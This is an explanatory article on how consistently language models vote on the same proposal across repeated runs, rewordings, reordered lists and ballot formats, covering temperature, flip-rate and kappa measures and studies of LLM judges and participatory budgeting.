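# How consistent are language models when they vote on the same proposal more than once?

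## What it means for a model's vote to be consistent

A language model votes consistently to the extent that it votes the same way each time it is given the same proposal. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask them which party to support, firms use them to recommend votes on shareholder proposals, and at least one blockchain organisation lets them cast votes that count. A vote here may be a yes or no to a spending plan, a choice among parties, a ballot over several projects, or a verdict on whether something breaks a rule. A flip is a change in the model's vote between two presentations of the same matter.

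If a council member voted yes on a motion and then no on the same motion later the same afternoon, the other members would want an explanation. Anyone can put the same proposal to a model thousands of times at little cost. What the result means depends on what changed between presentations and on how the model produces a vote.

### From a prompt to a vote

The prompt is the text a model receives, which consists of instructions, the proposal, the permitted answers and any supporting documents. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, the model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle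 starts again.

Usually the decoder samples, meaning that it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Take a model that can answer only yes or no, with score y for yes and score n for no. At temperature T the probability of yes is

P(yes) = e^(y/T) / (e^(y/T) + e^(n/T))

A high temperature pulls the two probabilities together and a low one pushes them apart. If P(yes) is p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because one run must give yes and the other no, in either order. Here is what that means when yes scores exactly one point more than no:

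| Temperature | Probability of yes | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The scores are the same in every row, so a model can have a fixed leaning towards yes and still give conflicting votes in four out of ten pairs of runs.

Researchers also differ in how they read a vote from a model's output. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used the probabilities that models gave to the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had models write a short answer and counted the first candidate named as the vote. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest,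 so one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different vote. No single score then gives the probability of a yes, and the only way to estimate it is to run the prompt many times and count the votes.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same vote

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so software generally treats it as an instruction to pick the top-scoring token every time. Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers warns that even at this setting, which should remove chance, "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". An API is the channel through which other software sends requests to the model.

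The cause is rounding. A model's scores come from an enormous number of additions, and the order of those additions can change the result because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits starts at 1,000 and adds 4 three times, it stays at 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away. If it adds the three 4s together first, it gets 12, and the total rounds to 1,010.

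Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this affects users. A server handles requests from many people in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software arranges its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can receive slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service. The paper shows that a graphics chip repeating the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same digits each time, which contradicts the popular explanation that the differences come from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The server's output is predictable given the whole set of requests, but each user controls only one of them.

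Such differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which last-digit differences can change which token ranks first. If a model answers with only yes or no, its vote is at risk of changing on proposals where the two answers are almost tied. A model that reasons first is at risk on more proposals, because the near-tie may occur at an incidental word well before the verdict.

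Engineers can write the underlying routines so that batch size no longer affects the result, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the software used to serve models has begun to include such routines. Votes can also change for reasons other than rounding. A provider may update a model without changing its name. A system that looks up documents before voting may find different ones the second time, so the model does not receive the same text twice.

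Users cannot set the temperature to zero on many recent models. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, fixes the setting on its Kimi K2.6 model. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. To measure how much such a model's votes vary from run to run, a researcher has to submit the same text repeatedly and count how often the vote changes.

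### Four comparisons

Suppose a model votes on a town's plan to spend €40,000 on a cycle path.

The simplest test is an identical repeat, in which the tester submits exactly the same text again. A consistent voter gives the same vote, and any flips are run-to-run variation. Few people would want a representative to decide a vote by coin toss without telling them, even if doing so might be defensible when a plan's merits balance exactly.

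Rewording a proposal is one kind of content-preserving change, which alters the wording, order or layout but not what is proposed or the reasons for it. A consistent voter should vote the same way on the reworded proposal. The hard part is making sure that the content has stayed the same. Moore and colleagues give the example of asking whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, beginning once with "Do you think" and once with "In your view". Both versions should get the same answer. Asking whether euthanasia should be legal is a different question, since a person can object to it morally and still want the law to allow it.

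A small change in wording can change the meaning of a question. When Moore and colleagues checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics, they threw out three for subtly changing the meaning. In one case, one version was about whether the government should provide undocumented immigrants with a path to citizenship, and the other was about whether doing so was the government's responsibility. Someone can favour the policy without believing the government has a duty to provide it, so answering yes to the first and no to the second would not be inconsistent.

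Framing presents the same proposal with a different emphasis or different claims about who supports it. If the new text says that the local cyclists' association backs the path, a voter might reasonably treat that as evidence that people will use it. A flip after framing is therefore harder to judge than a flip after rewording alone.

A consistent voter chooses the same option or project when the list is reordered. An order effect is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and recording only the letter of each answer can hide it. If the cycle path is option A on the first ballot and option B on the second, a model that answers "A" both times has changed its vote. Order can also carry information. If the prompt explains that experts ranked the projects from best to worst, a reordered list is a different ballot.

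When a proposal comes back after time has passed or someone has commented on it, a consistent model may still change its vote, so counting changed votes is not enough to judge consistency. If a month has passed and nothing relevant has happened, the vote should stay the same. If engineers have discovered that the path will flood every winter, a switch to no is legitimate updating, a change of vote because of new and relevant information or argument. An opponent who repeats the same objection more forcefully gives the model little reason to change its vote. The provider may also have replaced the model in the meantime, in which case two different systems have voted under the same name.

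A model can also fail in the opposite way, by approving every proposal regardless of its content. Such a model never changes its vote, so it can pass all four tests. To catch this, a tester has to change something that should affect the vote, for example by raising the price of the path to €40 million or asking whether the town should cancel it. A model that votes yes to both building the path and cancelling it has contradicted itself, even though its answer stayed the same.

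People don't always want a model's votes to be stable, and stability isn't always enough when they do. Moore and colleagues point out that a model standing in for a varied population may need to vary its answers. Qi and colleagues observe that repeated runs don't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### Measuring it

The flip rate is the most direct measure:

flip rate = number of items on which the vote changes / number of items compared

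If a model votes twice on each of 100 proposals and eight votes change, the flip rate is 8%. A common way to lower this rate is to have the model vote on each proposal several times and take the majority answer; Qi and colleagues use an odd number of runs to prevent ties. How much this helps depends on how evenly the model's votes split. If it votes yes in 90% of independent runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two majorities of five disagree less than 2% of the time. If it votes yes in 55% of runs, using majorities of five lowers the disagreement rate only from just under 50% to 48%.

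A flip rate measured after rewording contains this run-to-run variation too. The excess flip rate takes it out:

excess flip rate = flip rate after a content-preserving change − flip rate on identical repeats

If a model flips its vote on 12% of reworded proposals and on 8% of exact repeats, its excess flip rate is four percentage points. A tester who ran each wording only once would have no repeat rate to subtract, and so could not tell how much of the 12% the wording caused.

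A small excess flip rate can reflect a much larger shift in support. Suppose a model votes yes with probability p on one wording and q on another, and that runs are independent. The flip rate between the wordings is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The flip rate on repeats of the same wording, averaged over the two wordings, is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The excess is the difference between these rates, (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, support falls by 20 points with the new wording, but the excess flip rate is only 4 points. The repeats should cover both wordings because, in this example, repeats of the first alone would give an excess of 16 points, and repeats of the second alone would give minus 8.

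Where a question exists in more than two versions, researchers often use the consistency rate, the share of a model's answers that match its most frequent answer:

consistency rate = number of versions that receive the most frequent answer / number of versions

This number makes models look more consistent than they are. With two possible answers and five versions, the closest split is three against two, so the rate cannot fall below 60%. Votes decided by a fair coin would average about 69%. A rate of 80% means a split of four to one, in which four of the ten possible pairs of versions disagree.

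Cohen's kappa deals with a different distortion. Two sets of votes can agree often simply because both consist almost entirely of yeses. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance would produce, p_e, given how often each answer occurs:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen's kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a model approves 90% of proposals under each of two wordings, then by chance it would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them under both and reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under both, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. If its votes actually agree on 90% of proposals, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. With 100 proposals, the model would approve 85 under both wordings, reject five under both, and change its vote on ten, five in each direction. Of the ten proposals it rejected under the first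 wording, it would reject only five under the second.

Kappa can also mislead, because it falls as answers become lopsided. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost every verdict was yes. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that yes and no were about equally common, with the same 88% agreement, kappa rose to 0.77. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two sets of votes, but *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that the problem affects all measures of this family. A kappa therefore means little without the raw agreement and the share of yes votes. For the model that approves everything, chance agreement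 is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

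## Rewording an opinion question or a rule

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. The questions covered technology, public policy, work culture and education. ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote all 1,200 items. One of the two researchers checked that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, and about 7% needed minor corrections. The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer with only "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

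DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest consistency rate, about 91%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rates of around 90%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B scored lower. If every split was four answers to one, a rate of 91% means that 45% of the questions had one answer that differed from the other four.

The models differ much more on Cohen's kappa, calculated here between the answers to the original questions and the answers to the paraphrases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.665, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.642 and DeepSeek Reasoner 0.638, against 0.312 for LLaMA 3 70B and 0.307 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that LLaMA and GPT-3.5 are more sensitive to wording. They may be, but kappa would also be lower for a model that gave the same answer to most questions. If there are only two possible answers and a model matches its original answer 90% of the time, its kappa is about 0.66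 if it answers yes to 82% of questions, and about 0.32 if it answers yes to 92%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B gave the same answer as each other on 92.9% of prompts, which would be unsurprising if both answered yes to almost everything. The paper doesn't report how often each model gave each answer, so we can't tell from the kappas whether these two models are more sensitive to wording.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as consistent as the most consistent of the other models, but it agreed with each of them on only 33% to 48% of prompts.

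The researchers ran no identical repeats, so some of the flips may be run-to-run variation, even at temperature zero.

### Whether the paraphrases ask the same question

A more basic problem is that the paraphrases may not be equivalent. The paper includes one complete set as an example. The original question is whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students", and one paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who wants rich families to pay fees and poor students to get full grants can say no to the original and yes to the paraphrase without contradiction. Another paraphrase is whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, which would still leave students paying for rent and books. A third is about publicly funded college for all citizens, which a country could provide while charging foreign students.

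A model that changes its answer within this set may therefore be reading carefully enough to notice differences that would matter to a legislator, which a model that says yes six times may be ignoring. Alhetelah and Ahmad have published their dataset, so other researchers could check how many of the remaining 199 sets have the same problem. Until someone does, the 9% or 10% of answers that differ from the majority can't all be counted as mistakes.

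In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with judges, which are models that grade or classify other material. For each grading task, they used the original instructions and four rewordings. Annotators rated how far each pair of instructions called for the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. In one pair, the judge has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is "understandable" or whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and these can differ because a dense legal answer may be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

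As controls, Subasic and colleagues submitted identical prompts five times and gave the reworded instructions to ten human annotators as well as to the models. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for the models on identical prompts and 0.80 for people across the rewordings. The models' average kappa across the rewordings ranged from 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a dialogue to 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence. The people worked with the same imperfect paraphrases, so differences in meaning probably don't explain the whole gap.

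*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tested whether models choose to protect a living subject or an object first, screened its paraphrases more strictly. Two models compared each paraphrase with the original, and the researchers dropped it if either model found a change in meaning or in the constraints of the task. With the remaining paraphrases, the four models under test showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. Individual answers may still have changed, because the total stays the same if ten answers switch from subject to object and ten others switch from object to subject.

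Factual questions offer a cleaner test because the correct answer stays the same however the question is worded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that the answers often depended on the exact wording, even when the model had answered the original correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording. Two answers to different wordings disagreed about what was correct more often than two answers to the same wording, except for one model on a question set where it got only about 1% right. So wording affects answers beyond the random variation from sampling. Opinion questions have no answer key, so a test that rewords them depends entirely on the paraphrases meaning the same thing.

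### Values across topics, formats and languages

In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether models' survey answers were stable enough to reveal any values. Moore and colleagues tested this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their measure of inconsistency runs from 0, when the probabilities of the answers don't change, to about 0.46, when a model switches completely between two answers. Across related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants 0.29. Large models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases.

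The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. A person's answer counts as a probability of 0% or 100%, so any change of mind counts as a complete reversal. A model that moves from 55% yes to 45% yes shows only a small change, even though its vote has flipped.

Consistency also depended on the topic. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks in the United States, as on controversial ones. For GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. Chat models were consistent on women's rights but not on euthanasia, much like the human participants. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, varied less in consistency from topic to topic. These results are a concern for using models to vote, because proposals that need a vote are often controversial.

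Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested five models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, on the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They ran it four times each in English, Spanish and French. On either scale, four or five of the ten pairwise comparisons between models reversed from English to Spanish or French, though some of these reversals were between models with nearly equal scores. The general pattern held with new translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the choice of questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite an experiment with statements from voting-advice websites that found very few differences across five Western European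 languages.

Wording may matter less than the setting in which a model works. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording produced a statistically significant shift in 10% of comparisons between decisions, while changing the deployment context did so in 37%. A model that votes the same way when a tester rewords a question could still vote differently when it moves from a chat window to another product.

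### Rewriting the rule while the case stays the same

Voters often have to apply a rule, such as when they decide whether a grant meets the funding criteria or whether a member has broken the code of conduct. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote the rule and kept the case the same. They had language models read records of what AI agents had done and judge whether each agent had been safe or unsafe under a written policy. Agents are models that take actions such as sending emails or running code. The policy had six criteria, including whether the agent had helped with illegal activity or shared user data without permission.

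Each judge saw each case three times under the same policy, at temperature zero, to measure the flip rate on identical repeats. It then saw the case under rewritten policies. Three kinds of rewrite were meant to keep the content the same. One changed the syntax, for example from active to passive voice, another swapped in synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", and the third moved exceptions from the middle of a clause to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the duty, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify what, the default verdict and how serious a breach has to be. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

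As a control, Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The table shows the excess flip rate for each content-preserving rewrite and the plain flip rate for the control.

| Judge | Flips on identical repeats | Excess: syntax | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions moved | Excess: all three | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
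| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

All but one of the flips in the control went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a rule becomes more lenient, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy. Gemini-3-Flash, the judge most sensitive to rewording, changed 35% of its verdicts when the standard changed, while rewording added 7.6 points to its flip rate. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' claim that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones.

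Other judges fail this control. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of the criteria for grading answers to health questions, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for answers written by Gemma, a Google model, and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA. A model may also favor one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes models that mostly answered no both when asked whether an action was wise and when asked whether it was unwise or a mistake.

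There is also some reason to doubt the certificates of equivalence. The paper illustrates its rewrites with the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The version with the exception moved to the front permits sharing once someone has verified authorization. The original only forbids sharing without authorization, and leaves open whether there might be other reasons not to share. The synonym version replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", and a lawyer might object to both substitutions.

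If the full policies have the same flaw, the evidence against DeepSeek-V3.2 is much weaker, because nearly all its excess came from moving exceptions. The evidence against Gemini-3-Flash would still hold, because its largest excess, 10.4%, came from changes to syntax alone.

In one such case, an agent had republished public-health material on a blog, and human labellers considered this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified it as safe three times under the original policy and again after the syntax change. After the synonym change, it classified the same act as unsafe, with the explanation that the agent had not checked whether it was allowed to use copyrighted text.

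### Why random flips and wording flips need different remedies

GPT-5.6-sol gave different verdicts in 6.3% of pairs of identical runs, and rewording the policy did not measurably increase that rate. Gemini-3-Flash nearly always repeated its verdict when the text was the same, but rewording raised its rate of changed verdicts by 7.6 percentage points. Counting only the changes after rewording gives about 5.5% for GPT-5.6-sol and 8.7% for Gemini-3-Flash, which could lead someone to apply the same fix to both models.

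Running the same text several times and taking the majority should help GPT-5.6-sol. If its random flips were spread evenly over all cases, two majority verdicts, each from three runs, would disagree only about 0.6% of the time. Repetition would do little for Gemini-3-Flash except make its verdicts look more reliable. Three runs on one wording would usually give the same verdict, but rewording the text might reverse the verdict in all three.

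For a judge like Gemini-3-Flash, it makes more sense to collect verdicts on several wordings, or to set a standard template for every rule or proposal. Five wordings cost five times as much as one. Subasic and colleagues' selective method achieved 86% of the gain in robustness from using all five, at about twice the cost of a single wording. Operators of such a system should publish the split as well as the majority. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes the majority over three paraphrases, acknowledges that this can hide two-to-one splits.

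Random flips favour nobody in particular, but if wording moves votes in a predictable direction, the person who writes the proposal can try different versions on the model until one passes.

The difference between the two judges is less certain than it looks in the table. When Weng and colleagues collected results again later, Gemini-3-Flash flipped on 4.8% of identical repeats, with an excess of 3.2%. They suggest that providers may have updated their models in the meantime. The order of the judges also changed on a second policy, which was organised differently. GPT-5.4-mini's excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, the highest of the four judges they tested on it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. They did not run GPT-5.6-sol on this policy. A judge's good result on one organisation's rules is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another's.

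Gemini-3-Flash also returned many answers that the software could not read. The 7.6% flip rate excludes these answers, and would rise to 26.6% if every unreadable answer to a reworded policy counted as a flip. Unreadable ballots usually aren't counted in an election, so an organisation using a model to vote would need to decide in advance how to handle unreadable answers.

GPT-5.6-sol's −0.8% is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers define the reference verdict on each case as the majority of the three identical runs. If they counted flips against that majority, which is steadier than a single run, then subtracting the full flip rate between single runs removes too much, and the result could hide a real wording effect of a point or two.

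Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate GPT-5.6-sol as fragile, mainly because 31% of its flips happened on clear cases after a rewrite that preserved the content. That figure includes flips that would have happened without any rewording. Since GPT-5.6-sol flipped about as often on identical text, the rewording may not have caused most of these flips.

### Flips cluster on close questions

How well majority voting works depends on how random flips are distributed across cases. For example, a judge could have a disagreement rate of about 6.3% if it always gave the same answer on seven cases out of eight and chose between two answers with equal probability on the eighth. Majority voting wouldn't help this judge, because its answers to the first seven cases never change and a majority vote on the eighth would be as random as a single vote.

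*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a level of consistency between these extremes. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that depart from the most frequent verdict, averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten.

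When Yagubyan divided the questions at a flip rate of 10%, the 14 more stable ones averaged 2.9% and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. On a question where 24% of runs go against the majority, two runs disagree about 36% of the time. Some gap between the groups was inevitable because Yagubyan grouped the questions by flip rate. Still, the less stable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning, while those on factual knowledge were usually stable.

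Run-to-run variation explains only part of these figures. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer the first one. The test was also deliberately hard, since both answers to each question were good, and the judges had to pick a winner even when the difference was tiny. When they scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

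At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question was still at 50%. Yagubyan also reworded the judges' instructions for ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 comparisons. Some of those changes could be due to chance, because when a question is close, the majority can differ from one set of 20 runs to the next.

A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. The unsteady questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. An organisation could therefore run every proposal a few times, accept the verdict where all the runs agree, and send close votes to people.

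Rewording, by contrast, seems to add about as many flips on clear cases as on ambiguous ones. Weng and colleagues separated clear cases, where human labels agreed under a strict and a lenient standard, from ambiguous ones, where the labels differed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording added 3.3 points on the clear cases and 4.0 on the ambiguous ones, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it added 3.7 and 3.3. Asking people which proposals are contentious would therefore not reliably show where a model's vote depends on the wording.

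### Negations and exceptions in late 2026

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. They wrote 12 rules for counsellors in support conversations, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. They worded each rule as a plain requirement, as a negated sentence with the same meaning, with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice"), and with a matching exception ("this does not apply if the client has asked for advice"). Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged real and invented conversations under every version, in Korean and in English.

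The models changed their verdicts between two versions of a rule with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. On the invented conversations, the rate ranged from 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 10.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with English rules, and from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano with Korean rules. Agreement across three identical repeats (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.85 or higher for five of the six models, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the flips, although Han and Kim don't report an excess flip rate. Some flips may also be harmless, because the models could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable", and a switch between "met" and "not applicable" would often make no practical difference.

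Other flips reversed the outcome. One Korean rule required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, but then judged that this broke the rule. It judged that the counsellor had complied under the plain Korean version and both English versions. Checking the model's facts would not have caught the mistake, because it had misapplied the rule.

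Han and Kim recommend writing Korean rules as plain requirements where possible. When a rule contained a negation, condition or exception, the odds that two models would disagree were 5.6 times as high as for a plain requirement. Bylaws and funding criteria contain many such clauses, and not all of them can be rewritten as plain requirements.

Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that Han and Kim ran for reference, did much better. Its verdicts differed between the plain and negated versions in 3.5% of cases in Korean and none in English. Between the condition and exception versions, they differed in no cases in Korean and 2.2% in English. However, 9.5% of its verdicts were missing, mostly because it ran out of room to finish. It reasoned before answering, which the six smaller models did little or not at all, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning. Claude had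 also written the rules, and no person reviewed them before the test, so the Claude models may have had an advantage.

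## Participatory budgeting ballots: the order of projects and the form of the vote

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects such as playgrounds or bus shelters, the city works out what each would cost, and residents vote on which to fund from part of a public budget. Madrid, Paris and New York have all used it. The ballots can be long and turnout is usually low. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) used a public collection of these elections. Over 30% of them had at least 25 projects, and typically only 4% to 10% of residents voted. Researchers have therefore asked whether language models could fill in ballots for people who would not otherwise vote.

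A participatory budgeting ballot gives a model more ways to be inconsistent than a yes-or-no question does, because the projects have to appear in some order and the vote has to take some form. On an approval ballot, voters tick the projects they support, often up to a fixed number. On a ranked ballot, they list their favourites in order, and on a points ballot, they divide a fixed number of points among projects. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) tested six forms of ballot with about 1,800 people. Ticking up to a fixed number of projects, the form used in most real participatory budgeting elections, took the least time, and people felt that it expressed their preferences best.

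Reversing the list of projects normally doesn't change the ballot's content. Changing the form of the vote can affect which projects a voter selects, because someone who must choose exactly five may have to leave out a sixth that they also like. Still, a voter who ranks a project first should also tick it on a ballot that uses ticks and give it some points on one that uses points.

### The Zurich experiment

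*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B with 180 university students who had voted in an online experiment on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. The ballot listed 24 projects, one for every combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two prices. The researchers gave the models the same list and voting instructions, and collected 180 ballots from each model in each condition. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current models vote.

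To compare ballot forms, the researchers ranked the projects by total support under each form and calculated Kendall's τ between the rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of project pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across four ballot forms, the average τ was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Ignoring ties, this means that two ballot forms agreed on the order of about 90%, 86% and 73% of pairs on average. On the points ballot, LLaMA-2 often gave out more than the ten points allowed.

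GPT-4 Turbo's votes could differ completely between the two ballot forms. In one set of ballots, it approved safe bike paths, bike repair workshops, bike lanes and a bike trailer for residents to borrow, but included none of these on its ranked ballot. There it put car-free Sunday festivals first, followed by a cooking workshop for children, speed bumps, a car-free street and a free bathing area. Its reasons for the ranking, such as community building and road safety, were sensible, so someone reading only that ballot would have had no reason to suspect an inconsistency.

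Some of this is run-to-run variation. All 180 ballots from a model in one condition came from the same prompt, unless the researchers added a description of a particular voter. Two GPT-4 Turbo ballots typically shared three or four of their five projects at temperature 1, and two or three at 1.5. At temperature 0, LLaMA-2 gave the same ballot every time, but GPT-4 Turbo did not. Yang and colleagues suspected that the two systems apply the temperature setting differently, though the rounding differences described earlier could also be the cause.

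This variation had little effect on the totals, because random differences between ballots largely cancel out over 180 votes. When the researchers changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, each model's overall ranking of the projects changed little (τ above 0.8).

Changing the list had a larger effect. In one test Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the projects, and in another they kept the order but reversed the ID numbers. Reversing the order gave a τ of −0.2 for LLaMA-2. If that figure compares the model's two rankings, about 60% of pairs swapped places, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The chart also shows the students' ranking as a baseline, so this reading is not certain. GPT-4 Turbo was less affected by the reversed list, but reversing the ID numbers, which have nothing to do with a project's merits, moved some of its lowest-ranked projects towards the top.

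The obvious explanation would be that the models preferred the projects listed first. Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's ID number and its rank, but this is weak evidence against it. With only 24 projects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, and LLaMA-2's was 0.33 when the list was reversed. A linear correlation would also miss a preference for the middle of the list, or for both ends. People respond to the order of projects on real ballots too, as *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) notes, but the Zurich students all saw the same order, so the experiment can't show whether order affected the models more than the students.

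The researchers also gave each simulated voter a persona, a short description based on one student's survey answers about districts, categories and costs. This changes whom the model is voting for, so a different vote does not count as a flip. Personas brought the models' overall rankings closer to the students', raising τ from 0.39 to 0.54 for GPT-4 Turbo and from −0.04 to 0.12 for LLaMA-2. But with personas, GPT-4 Turbo gave more votes to the voter's own district and favourite category than the students had.

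### Asking each question in both orders

An order effect is easier to measure when there are only two options. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) studied augmented democracy, the idea that each citizen could have a software agent that votes on individual policies on their behalf. Their data were 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They further trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

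They put each pair to the model twice, once in each order, and counted how often it picked the same policy:

order consistency = pairs on which the model picks the same policy in both orders / all pairs

Gudiño and colleagues call this the consistency rate, but it differs from the measure of that name used for paraphrases. A model that answers at random would score 50%, and one that always answers "A" would score zero. Before the extra training, the models always answered "A" at temperature zero.

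After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B generally scored above 70%. LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B did not, although their predictions were about as accurate. LLaMA-2 7B was the most accurate model, at 77%, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training examples included both orders to counter this bias, but training reduced it without removing it.

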